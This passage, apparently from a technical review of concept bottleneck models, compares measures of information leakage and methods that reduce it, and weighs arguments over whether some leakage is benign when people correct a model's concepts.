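In the second example, the surplus and the conditional information are both zero because the true concepts already determine the label, but the leaky model can still fail under intervention. If its predictor infers the label from the irrelevant concept, correcting that concept can change a right answer to a wrong one. Both measures are also zero for all six models in the first table of this section, because their concept sets were complete, so neither measure could distinguish the model that lost 67 points from the one that lost none. CTL can distinguish them, but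 it examines one concept at a time and misses the code in the third example.

Scores for different kinds of leakage can rank the same models differently. On the celebrity photographs, Debole and colleagues found that the model trained on LLaVA's labels had the highest LEAK of the five they compared and the second-lowest OIS. On the birds, the standard bottleneck had the highest LEAK, at 0.10, and the lowest OIS. Some disagreement is reasonable, since LEAK measures information about the task and OIS measures information about other concepts. The OIS values of Debole and colleagues are also not comparable with those of Parisini and colleagues. The first group compares how much a model such as a random forest relies on each concept, while the second compares the accuracy of neural networks.

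Mutual information involving continuous values also has to be estimated. In a test set, nearly every photograph gets a slightly different concept value, such as 0.9031 or 0.9034, so a lookup table could recover every label from the values. That would not be evidence of leakage, so an estimator has to ignore these accidental differences while still detecting a real code. Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distance between each example and its three nearest neighbours. With few examples, this method can miss a code that depends on very small differences, even if the predictor has learned to use it. ICL has another problem because it divides by the entropy of continuous variables, which depends on the scale used to measure them.

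All of these measures also need true concept labels, which builders often lack. Labels from another model are a risky substitute. Debole and colleagues found that Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision and 90% recall on the bird photographs, but only 18% precision and 64% recall on synthetic 3D shapes. A leakage score calculated against the shape labels would mostly measure how far the concepts differ from Grounding DINO's mistakes.

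## Methods that reduce leakage and what they cost

When a concept set is incomplete, part of a bottleneck model's accuracy comes from leaked information, so removing the leakage should lower accuracy. If accuracy does not drop, either the missing information reaches the output by another path or the leakage is still there.

### Passing on only yes or no

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1, which discards the decimals that carried the code in the coin-flip example. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Margeloiu and colleagues recommended combining rounding with independent training.

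*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of bottleneck model on the bird photographs. A jointly trained model identified 70.8% of the species correctly with soft concepts and 65.0% with hard ones. Under independent training, the hard model scored 64.4% and the soft one 63.9%, so rounding the concepts did not lower accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* attributes the lower accuracy of independent training to the lack of communication between encoder and predictor.

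Rounding lowers accuracy more when concepts are missing. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a test of a decision tree that predicted bird species from only 45 attributes. The tree was 55.6% accurate with soft values and 46.5% accurate with hard ones.

Rounding also discards real uncertainty about concepts. If a branch hides a bird's legs, a value of 0.5 for "black legs" is more accurate than a 1. Lockhart and colleagues keep some of this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder several times with different random units switched off. After rounding, an unclear concept comes out as 1 in some runs and 0 in others. This method beat plain rounding on two synthetic datasets in which uncertainty helps with the task. On two others, whose concepts are unrelated to the task, accuracy stayed near 50%, as expected without leakage.

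Other hard models draw random samples. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a version that treats each concept probability $p$ as the bias of a coin. It draws several sets of 0s and 1s and averages the predictor's outputs. With one concept and many samples, the average approaches

$$p\,f(1) + (1-p)\,f(0),$$

which still depends on $p$, so some of the soft value gets back in. In the coin-flip example, the encoder outputs 0.9 or 0.7 when the feature is present, depending on the label. A predictor with $f(1) = 0.6$ and $f(0) = 0$ would turn these into 0.54 and 0.42, on opposite sides of the 0.5 cut-off. A predictor trained on true labels would not learn such values, because the true concept is no help in guessing the coin flip. This is a reason to keep independent training even when the concepts are hard.

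### Concepts that depend on one another

Bird attributes tend to go together, and a model that predicts each hard concept separately can't use this. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the encoder autoregressive, which means that it predicts the concepts one at a time and takes the earlier answers into account:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}).$$

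If the model has already predicted black wings, for example, it can raise the probability of a black back. The encoder then captures the relation between the two concepts, and the predictor still receives only 0s and 1s. Havasi and colleagues also added a side channel of hard, unnamed variables to learn information that the concepts leave out.

Papers disagree about whether autoregressive models improve accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues found that an autoregressive model got 76.1% of the birds right, compared with 70.8% for their soft, jointly trained model. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the autoregressive model scored 75.5% and the standard bottleneck 77.6%. The two autoregressive scores are close, so the disagreement comes mostly from the baselines. Koh and colleagues got 80.1% from joint training on the same birds, which suggests that the 70.8% baseline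 was weak.

The chain also makes interventions harder. If a person corrects the last concept, the predictions for earlier concepts should change too, but the model only predicts later concepts from earlier ones. Havasi and colleagues estimate the updated predictions by weighted random sampling. Predicting concepts one after another is also slow.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) avoided the chain in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. As Hoffmann and colleagues explain, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ for each concept's logit and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the logits vary together. The model draws samples from this distribution and converts them into yes-or-no concepts. If a person sets the logits of some concepts $S$ to new values $\eta'_S$, the means of the remaining concepts $R$ shift to

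$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{R,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S).$$

Suppose the logits for "black wing" and "black belly" have means of 0.5 and −0.2, variances of 1, and a covariance of 0.6. If a person sets only the wing's logit to 3, the belly's mean logit becomes $-0.2 + 0.6\,(3 - 0.5) = 1.3$. The probability of a black belly at the mean logit rises from 45% to 79%.

Hoffmann and colleagues freeze a trained bottleneck model and train only a small module that predicts the covariances. Training took about 12 minutes on the bird photographs, compared with more than two hours for a stochastic model trained from scratch. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.4%, and the model improved faster than the original as they corrected more concepts. A second version, which simulates interventions during training, responded best to corrections but took nearly four hours, so it saved no time. They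 tested only on these photographs and did not report a leakage score.

These models limit leakage because the predictor receives hard concepts. The covariances recover some of the accuracy that hard concepts lose, and a person can inspect them. The models do not remove leakage from the encoder's internal values. In the earlier test with missing image properties, the values before rounding reduced uncertainty about properties useful for the task by 24.3% on MPI3D in a stochastic model and 28.1% in a standard one. On Shapes3D, the reduction was larger in the stochastic model, at 21.8% compared with 18.1% in the standard one.

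### Charging for extra information

Another approach changes the training penalty so that information beyond the label costs something. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, which minimise

$$L = L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t(c_j)\big)^2$$

for each training example.

The first two terms are the output and concept penalties of joint training, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. The last term, which is new, measures how far the concept's variable $z_j$ lies from a target $t(c_j)$ that depends only on the true label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of this penalty.

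If every "yes" produced exactly 3 and every "no" exactly −3, the variable could carry no other information. Real encoders deviate slightly from these targets, and a predictor could extract extra information from the deviations, so the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each variable. Suppose the encoder represents a coin flip by outputting 3.1 or 2.9 instead of 3. With the noise added, the predictor can identify the flip correctly only 54% of the time. Outputting 4 or 2 raises this to 84%, but makes the extra penalty 100 times as large.

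The fixed targets also simplify interventions. To mark a concept as "yes", a person sets its variable to 3 instead of using the 95th percentile of its past values, as Koh and colleagues did with logits.

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty removed all measurable information about the missing properties, and task accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. This drop is desirable because models with hard concepts scored about the same on that task. Concept accuracy hardly changed. On the bird dataset, it fell from 96.3% to 95.8%.

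A low leakage score did not always mean that leakage had stopped helping the model. On Shapes3D, a weak penalty cut the score from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still classified every object correctly, while hard concepts supported only about 30% accuracy. Either a little leaked information was enough for the task, or the small classifiers that measure leakage missed some of it. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, even the strongest penalty only lowered the score from 18.5% to 17.6%. The researchers acknowledge that removing all leakage is difficult on highly varied datasets. They also compared their model with a standard one that had no noise, so their results don't separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty.

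A builder must choose $\gamma$ without knowing the leakage, because nobody has labels for the properties that a concept set leaves out. The researchers suggest using other scores as a guide, including the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), whose ranking of the models correlated with the ranking by leakage at 0.66 to 0.90. However, Parisini and colleagues found this score unreliable, as the previous section explained.

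Galliamov and colleagues penalise a different quantity, $I(X;\hat C)$, the total information that the predicted concepts hold about the input. This total includes legitimate information, since a variable that correctly indicates black wings must depend on the photograph. The concept penalty counteracts the information penalty and should preserve that legitimate part. They add two versions of the information penalty, one based on entropies and one that estimates the information directly, to seven kinds of bottleneck model.

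On the bird dataset, the penalty using the direct estimate lowered the OIS of the soft, jointly trained model from 4.69 to 2.00, while accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%. Removing the most useful half of the concepts gave the model more to gain from leakage, and the penalty then reduced OIS proportionally less, from 16.29 to 13.23.

In Galliamov and colleagues' results on a set of animal photographs, the entropy version lowered task accuracy in four of the seven models and concept accuracy in all seven, mostly by about a point or less. These figures do not support their summary that accuracy was uniformly higher and concept predictions were equal or better.

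The explanation is also doubtful. In measurements taken during training, the standard bottleneck model compressed the input more than the penalised versions did, although the penalty is meant to increase compression. The paper suggests that standard models compress too much and lose useful features. This may be true, but then it is unclear why penalising $I(X;\hat C)$ would help. The paper also tests six penalty strengths and finds no clear pattern.

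### Changing the predictor

The tree method from the previous section can also control leakage. At test time, the hard tree first assigns each example to a branch. Only the extended branches use soft values, so a person can see which predictions depend on leaked information.

The available attributes in one branch could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. Its extension uses the encoder's confidence that the bird has a solid breast pattern, with a cut-off at 70%. The user can accept the extension or stop at the hard branch, which predicts its most common species. Before extending a branch, the method calibrates the probabilities so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, except for jointly trained encoders, whose values don't represent confidence.

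This control loses most of the accuracy gained from soft values. With 45 attributes, the hard tree classified 46.5% of the birds correctly, the tree with extensions 47.4%, and a tree that could use soft values everywhere 55.6%. With concept values from a jointly trained encoder, the tree with extensions reached 56.6%, but its extra tests are harder to interpret.

SupCBM, the model that Sun and colleagues propose, has no trained predictor. GPT-4 lists five visible parts for each class, such as a beak or a wing, and six descriptions of each part. A fixed table $\mathcal{I}$ records which concepts belong to which class, with $\mathcal{I}_{ij} = 1$ if concept $i$ is on the list for class $j$ and 0 otherwise. The score for class $j$ is the sum of its concepts' probabilities:

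$$l_j = \sum_i c_i\,\mathcal{I}_{ij}.$$

Sun and colleagues argue that a predictor eliminates leakage if each concept shared by two classes adds the same amount to both scores. The predictor then can't use information hidden in the shared concepts to tell the classes apart, and must rely on the concepts they don't share.

But the encoder can still encode extra information in the concepts that differ. Its training penalizes wrong class predictions, which encourages it to raise all of a class's concepts whenever the image looks like that class. The labels have the same effect, because each training image gets labels only from its own class's list. If GPT-4 lists "pointed beak" for one species but not for another, a photograph of the second species is labelled "no" even if the bird's beak is pointed. The encoder therefore learns to predict whether "pointed beak" is on the species' list, which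 is information about the class.

SupCBM classified 86.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 86.4% for a classifier that uses the network's features without concepts. To support their claim about leakage, Sun and colleagues removed each model's most important concepts. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest, but this could also happen because each class depends on a short fixed list of concepts. Sun and colleagues don't report a leakage score.

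When the encoder and predictor are both linear, they can also cancel the bottleneck between them. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that many recent models compute concepts as $W_c\,h$, where $h$ is the image's embedding, and the output as $W_f W_c\,h$. The product $W_f W_c$ is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the embedding. Such models scored above 85% on a set of 100 image classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two layers of the encoder so that the matrices no longer merge. The concepts are still soft numbers, though, and can leak in the other ways.

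### Keeping the side channel separate

A side channel can carry information that the named concepts miss, but it can also duplicate those concepts. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to keep a residual layer separate from the concepts.

- Whitening is the method that Zabounidis had already used for the tag-playing robots.
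- A decorrelation penalty adds up the squared covariances between concepts and residual.
- A mutual information penalty also catches relations that are not linear. A helper network learns to predict the residual from the concepts. If its predictions fit the residual of the same image better than one from another image, the residual repeats information about the concepts, and the penalty grows with the gap.

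During training, the predictor received the true concept values, and its gradients flowed back only through the residual. This kept leakage out of the concept values, so the experiment isolates overlap between the concepts and the residual.

The table gives results for the bird photographs, for which the concepts were nearly complete. In the last two columns, the model received either concepts from another image or a random residual. A model that relies on its concepts should perform poorly with the wrong concepts but still perform well with a random residual.

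| Residual | Normal accuracy | True concepts | Wrong concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| No separation | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Decorrelation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Without separation, the model did almost as well with another bird's attributes as with its own, so the named concepts contributed little. Correcting the concepts still raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%, and a builder who ran only that test would have been reassured. Whitening and decorrelation reduced leakage somewhat. The mutual information penalty reduced it much more but lowered accuracy by about three points.

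In another test, the concepts were 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and the model had to choose among 100 classes, so it needed the residual. Every model with a residual got 60% right, compared with 11% without one. When given the wrong category, three of the versions got 59% right and the one with the mutual information penalty got 8%. That version also gained the most from being given the true category, reaching 83%.

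Separating the residual from the concepts can't make up for poor concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained on the original bird labels, which are noisy because annotators judged each photograph individually. The bottleneck without a residual was 47% accurate, and supplying the "true" concepts lowered this to 37%. Models with a residual made little use of the concepts and scored 73% to 77%. The mutual information penalty made the model depend more on these unreliable concepts.

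### Results side by side

Results in the table are comparable within a row but not between rows. The arrows run from the baseline to the treated model. "Impurity" is the OIS reported by Galliamov and colleagues. "Missing properties" is the reduction in uncertainty about properties outside the concept set, from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. "Wrong concepts" is the accuracy that Zabounidis and colleagues measured with another image's concepts. Lower is better for all three.

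| Method (baseline) | Data | Task accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts (soft, joint) | Birds | 70.8% → 65.0% | Impurity 4.69 → 4.31 |
| Autoregressive hard concepts (soft, joint) | Birds | 70.8% → 76.1% | Impurity 4.69 → 3.90 |
| Stochastic (standard bottleneck) | Birds | 77.6% → 73.5% | Missing properties 3.8% → 3.6% |
| Post-hoc stochastic (hard bottleneck) | Birds | 67.4% → 68.4% | Not reported |
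| Minimal, weak penalty (standard bottleneck) | MPI3D | 99.9% → 92.7% | Missing properties 28.1% → 10.7% |
| Minimal, strong penalty (standard bottleneck) | MPI3D | 99.9% → 24.9% | Missing properties 28.1% → 0.0% |
| Minimal, strong penalty (standard bottleneck) | Birds | 77.6% → 73.5% | Missing properties 3.8% → 2.4% |
| Penalty on total information (soft, joint) | Birds | 70.8% → 72.6% | Impurity 4.69 → 2.00 |
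| Tree with extensions (soft tree) | Birds, 45 attributes | 55.6% → 47.4% | No overall score |
| Tree with extensions (soft tree) | Hospital records | 83.1% → 82.1% | No overall score |
| SupCBM (LaBo, an earlier bottleneck) | Birds | 83.8% → 86.0% | No score |
| Mutual information penalty (plain residual) | Birds | 79% → 76% | Wrong concepts 75% → 19% |
| Mutual information penalty (plain residual) | CIFAR-100 | 60% → 60% | Wrong concepts 59% → 8% |

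### Beyond image classification

The hospital records are the only data in the table that are not images. They come from MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients, and the task was to predict whether a patient would recover or die. The concepts were 18 indicators of how badly six organ systems were failing. All the concept models scored between about 82% and 84%, so controlling leakage made little difference. An ordinary network scored 92.7%, evidently because the indicators left out a good deal that matters for survival.

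Researchers have tried some of these methods on policies. The robot defenders were trained with whitening, and LICORICE passes on hard values for its discrete concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues mention a study by Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) that applied a mutual information penalty to reinforcement learning agents and reported higher rewards. Higher rewards do not show that leakage fell, and Zabounidis and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had measured how well such methods reduce leakage between concepts and a residual.

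None of the studies in the table used a reward model. The closest attempt in a reward model is ArmoRM, which subtracts verbosity from its other scores. Stochastic bottlenecks would be a natural method to try, because CB-RM already predicts a mean and a variance for each concept score and would only need to add the covariances. Laguna worked on both CB-RM and the post-hoc stochastic method, but the stochastic paper covers only the bird photographs.

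## Whether leakage is always harmful

Several methods in the previous section reduced leakage but also lowered accuracy. Most researchers still regard leakage as a defect to remove wherever possible. In a position paper at ICML 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that builders should often keep some leakage and learn to control it.

### Three objections to leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga sorts the usual objections into claims about interventions, interpretability and safety.

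Interventions become unreliable because correcting a concept can disturb the extra information and make the answer worse, when the person making the correction expects the answer to improve. In the coin-flip example, raising the concept value from 0.7 to 0.9 made the concept more accurate but the answer wrong.

Leakage makes explanations incomplete because the predictor uses more information than the concept names convey. If a "wing colour" value also encodes beak shape, someone reading the concept values can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

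The safety objection to leakage is that it lets the model use shortcuts. The extra information may be a cue that happened to work in training, such as the background of a photograph, or something the model should not use, such as a person's gender. Leakage can also make interventions fail when the inputs change.

### Interventions on unfamiliar images

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained bottleneck models on clean images and tested them on images with "salt and pepper" noise, random specks covering up to about 10% of the picture. A person can still see that a speckled bird has black wings, so correcting the model's concept predictions should restore its accuracy.

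Correcting every concept did restore the standard bottleneck's accuracy on noisy images to its level on clean ones. Each correction sets a concept's value to 1 or 0 regardless of the image, so once a person has corrected them all, the predictor receives the same input as it would for a clean photograph.

Corrections worked much less well in Concept Embedding Models, because the network computes two lists of numbers for each concept from the noisy image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only chooses between them. Even with every concept corrected, the predictor receives numbers unlike those it was trained on, and its accuracy stayed well below its level on clean images. Models with a side channel have the same weakness, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning.

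One proposed minimum standard is that, after a person corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only the corrected values. A model that fails this standard would be more accurate if it predicted optimally from those values and ignored all other information from the image.

Their own model, MixCEM, keeps the leaked information but reduces it when the input looks unfamiliar. Each concept has a fixed "present" list and a fixed "absent" list, which are the same for every image. The network adds a residual $r_i(x)$ computed from the image:

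$$e_i(x) = \bar e_i + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i(x).$$

Here $\bar e_i$ is the fixed list, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and $H$ is its entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.95, the entropy is about 0.29 and 71% of the residual gets through. At 0.6, only 3% gets through. This works because the noisy images made the concept predictions less certain. Training also rewards correct predictions from the fixed lists alone, and switches off residuals at random so that the predictor learns to work without them.

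On clean photographs with only a quarter of the bird concepts, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the Concept Embedding Model and 56.5% for a standard bottleneck. With noise, MixCEM was usually at or above the minimum standard, unlike the other models that pass on extra information. The largest gap was on animal photographs with about a tenth of the concepts, where MixCEM was about 48% ahead of the Concept Embedding Model after corrections.

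MixCEM fell below the standard on CIFAR-10 and, for part of the test, on photographs of celebrities, where the concept labels are unreliable. It also depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calibrate the probabilities after training, but a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about a kind of image it wasn't trained on. And nobody can correct a concept if the image is too noisy for a person to tell, for example, whether the wings are black.

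Leaked information is useful after an intervention only if the intervention leaves it in place, but it can then mislead the predictor when the input is unusual.

### Why an accurate model may have to leak

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage begins with the case where a model's concept set is incomplete. A model without the concept "has scales" can't reliably recognise reptiles unless information about scales leaks past the concepts it does have.

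One reply is that builders should add the missing concepts. Language and vision models can now suggest and label concepts cheaply, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that bottlenecks built this way still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks in their developers' own tests. The approach also needs concepts that people can put into words and a model that performs well on the subject, and a specialised field may not have these.

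The defence also assumes that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy for an interpretable model, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies to support this. The assumption is weaker when the bottleneck is meant to let people control the system. Adding concepts can also work better than allowing leakage. In the robot tag game that Zabounidis and colleagues studied, adding two named concepts helped the defenders much more than adding unnamed numbers did.

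### Sufficiency and localization

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it fills the gaps in a concept set without interfering with the concepts. The definition splits the representation of each concept, $\hat C_i$, into a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Let $R$ be all the residuals together and $C_{-i}$ all the concepts except concept $i$. Benign leakage meets two conditions:

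$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information in the input that is relevant to the output but missing from the concepts. Localization means that the part a person can change contains the concept's contribution to the output, and the residual doesn't duplicate that contribution.

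Suppose there are four equally common bird species, each with a unique combination of wing colour and beak shape, which have two possible values each. Wing colour is a named concept and beak shape is not. Wing colour provides 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the species, so sufficiency requires the residual to encode beak shape, which provides the other. If the residual encodes only beak shape, the named value still adds 1 bit and localization holds. If the residual also encodes wing colour, the named value adds nothing and localization fails. The predictor could then ignore the named value, and correcting it might change nothing.

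The definition excludes codes like the one in the coin-flip example, because an intervention there overwrites the only number that holds the extra information. Leakage can be benign only if the extra information is stored somewhere else, such as in a side channel or in the lists of numbers in a Concept Embedding Model.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that even benign leakage does not guarantee useful interventions. Interventions also depend on the predictor, which could give little weight to a clean wing-colour value.

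### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss. It measures the output error after replacing every concept with its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The notation $g(x \mid C := c)$ means that the encoder processes the image, and then the true labels $c$ replace its concept values, leaving any residual unchanged. The predictor learns from the correct concepts plus any information in the residual. This takes one extra run of the predictor per example, which lengthened the training of a Concept Embedding Model by about 10%. In a standard bottleneck, which has no residual, training approaches independent training as the weight on this term grows.

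A short proof connects the loss to sufficiency. If the predictor can represent the true relation between its inputs and the output, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the output:

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

$H(Y \mid C)$ depends only on the data, so training can't change it. Lowering the loss therefore means raising $I(Y; R \mid C)$, the useful information in the residual.

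The proof assumes that a correction changes only the part of the representation assigned to the concept. It also does not rule out a residual that duplicates the concepts. In the four-species example, a residual that encodes both wing colour and beak shape reaches the same loss as one that encodes only the beak.

Espinosa Zarlenga offers a hypothesis to fill this gap. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first, and it is simpler for the predictor to read the wing colour from the corrected value than for the encoder to store it a second time. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no penalty for wrong concepts. The only guidance came from the new loss, which overwrote 22 of the network's internal units with true concept values during training. Afterwards, the network's own values for those units predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%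 (guessing gives 50%), and correcting them improved its answers.

An experiment described in the previous section suggests the opposite. Zabounidis and colleagues also gave the predictor true concept values throughout training, but without a penalty to keep the unnamed residual separate from the concepts, the residual still duplicated most of the information in them. Any preference for simple solutions was not enough to prevent this.

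### A test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment uses the bird photographs with 7 randomly chosen groups of related attributes out of 28, which leaves 22 of the 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared a standard bottleneck, trained independently to keep leakage low, with a model that adds 500 unnamed units to the 22 concepts. The larger model was trained with the full-intervention loss at a weight of 5.

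| | 22 concepts, independent training | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units, with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The leaky model was far more accurate than the standard bottleneck, and its concept values were about as good. It remained more accurate however many concepts were corrected. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the standard bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected, which confirms that it used information from outside the concepts.

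Espinosa Zarlenga then examined the predictors, which are weighted sums, to see whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. On average, the five heaviest weights for each species in the leaky model included 4.3 of the five heaviest in the standard bottleneck. Two standard bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5 of their five heaviest. Without the new loss, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the standard bottleneck. Five units chosen at random from the 522 would share about 0.05.

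The loss also repaired other models that had responded poorly to corrections when they had only 22 concepts, including jointly trained bottlenecks that pass on logits. With all 112 concepts, those models had responded to corrections even without the loss, although corrections improved some of them only slightly. The problem was therefore the combination of leakage and missing concepts.

On four other sets of concepts, results were similar for models that had a separate place for the leaked information. With only 9 of 85 animal attributes, a jointly trained bottleneck with no side channel, trained with the new loss, did better than the independent one before any corrections, then got worse as corrections overwrote the leaked information. On photographs of 717 kinds of scene, with about 20 training pictures for each, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the unnamed units at random during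 training to stop them from memorising the pictures.

### How much the bird test can settle

Espinosa Zarlenga uses concept accuracy, response to corrections and predictor weights as proxies for interpretability because other researchers do. Comparing weights is the least convincing of the three, because it shows which units have the heaviest weights but not how much the rest contribute together. Five concepts with values of 1 and weights of 1 add 5 points to a species' score, while 500 unnamed units with values of 1 and weights of 0.02 add 10. The unnamed units' values also have no fixed range, so a small weight on a unit with large values can matter more than a heavy weight on a concept.

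The corrections in this test always supplied true values. Wrong values would show more directly whether the model depends on its concepts, as they did for Zabounidis and colleagues.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that incomplete explanations are not unique to leaky models, because a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. This conflates explaining why a bird is a certain species with explaining why the model predicts that species. The standard bottleneck's 22 values can't explain the former, but they do determine the prediction, so a person can reconstruct every answer, including the wrong ones. In the leaky model, 500 unnamed numbers also affect the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga is still right that a partial explanation of a model that is right 73% of the time may be more useful than a full explanation of one that is right 48% of the time.

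Espinosa Zarlenga considers the shortcut objection legitimate but treats it as a separate problem, and the defence does not try to refute it. In the slides for the conference talk, Espinosa Zarlenga likewise doubts only the objections about interventions and interpretability.

Sufficiency may even encourage shortcuts, because it requires the residual to hold *all* the information in the input that helps to predict the output. If each species appears against its own kind of background in training, the background helps to predict the species, and a residual that left it out would be less sufficient. Neither condition distinguishes features of the bird, such as its beak, from features of the background.

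In the earlier study, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Koh and colleagues' bird photographs, in which species and background are linked during training but not afterward. One of the models was a Concept Embedding Model trained with interventions, in a way Espinosa Zarlenga describes as close to the full-intervention loss. With an incomplete concept set and every concept corrected, it was more than 10 points less accurate than MixCEM. MixCEM's training loss also corrects every concept, but it removes the residual before scoring the prediction. The full-intervention loss keeps the residual, so it never trains the predictor to work without it.

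### Correcting some concepts and not others

A person using a model with a hundred concepts will rarely check them all. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, study what happens when someone corrects only a few.

Intervention harm is the average output loss after correcting a set of concepts minus the average loss before. Endpoint harm is this difference after correcting every concept, and partial harm is the difference at any earlier stage.

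They first prove that interventions can do harm even when the representation comes very close to benign leakage. Their construction has one named concept and one missing concept, each a coin flip with a value of 0 or 1. For example, the output to predict could be the named concept plus 10 times the missing one, and the encoder could get the named concept wrong 1% of the time. The residual is 0 if the missing concept equals the *encoder's* value for the named concept, and 1 if it differs.

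Suppose the named concept is 1 and the missing one is 0, so the correct output is 1. The encoder wrongly gives the named concept a value of 0. The residual is 0 because this value matches the missing concept's, so the predictor correctly infers that the missing concept is 0. It outputs 0, which is off by 1. A person then corrects the named concept to 1. The residual is still 0, so the predictor now infers that the missing concept is also 1 and outputs 11, which is off by 10.

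The average squared error over all cases rises from 0.01 to 1, even though localization holds exactly and the residual falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 of 1 bit. Making the error rarer and the multiplier larger than 10 can make the shortfall arbitrarily small and the harm arbitrarily large.

The correction makes the model's errors larger but not more common, since the output is wrong 1% of the time before and after. Larger errors matter more when the output is a number, such as a reward, than when it is a species name. The full-intervention loss would also penalise this model heavily, because its error is large when the concept is correct. The proof therefore shows only a gap in the definition of benign leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the definition alone does not make interventions useful.

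The experiments test the loss itself. Verghese and colleagues point out that it checks only the final stage, with every concept corrected, and places no direct limit on the stages before. They add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. Let $S$ be a random set of corrected concepts, $i$ one more concept, and $\ell$ the output loss for an example:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\; 0)\big].$$

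Training could reduce this penalty by distorting the concept predictions, so Verghese and colleagues let it adjust only the residual and the predictor.

For the bird photographs, the researchers drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 attributes and trained models with 32 unnamed units on each set. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained with neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. In models trained with the full-intervention loss, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019. The table shows how the average loss changed as the concepts were corrected. Concept error, the mean squared difference between predicted and labelled concepts, was 0.1410 in models trained with neither loss.

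| Training | Task accuracy | Largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful stage | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-intervention loss | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 0.1558 |
| Full-intervention and monotonic losses | 78.1% | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 0.1461 |

With the full-intervention loss alone, the model at some point performed worse than with no corrections in nine out of ten orders of correction. The monotonic loss reduced this to about half. Both kinds of training made the concept predictions somewhat less accurate than using neither loss.

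The share of harmful orders makes the problem look bigger than it was, because Verghese and colleagues counted any rise in loss above 0.00000001 as harmful. A rise of 0.0054 is roughly equivalent to the model's probability for the right species falling from 80% to 79.6%. But the losses are averages over 2,374 test photographs, so a correction that barely changes the average can still turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular bird.

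Harm was greater when the concepts left more of the task unexplained. In a simulation with 5 named concepts and 2 to 15 missing ones, giving the missing concepts more influence on the output increased endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders, but not the largest partial harm.

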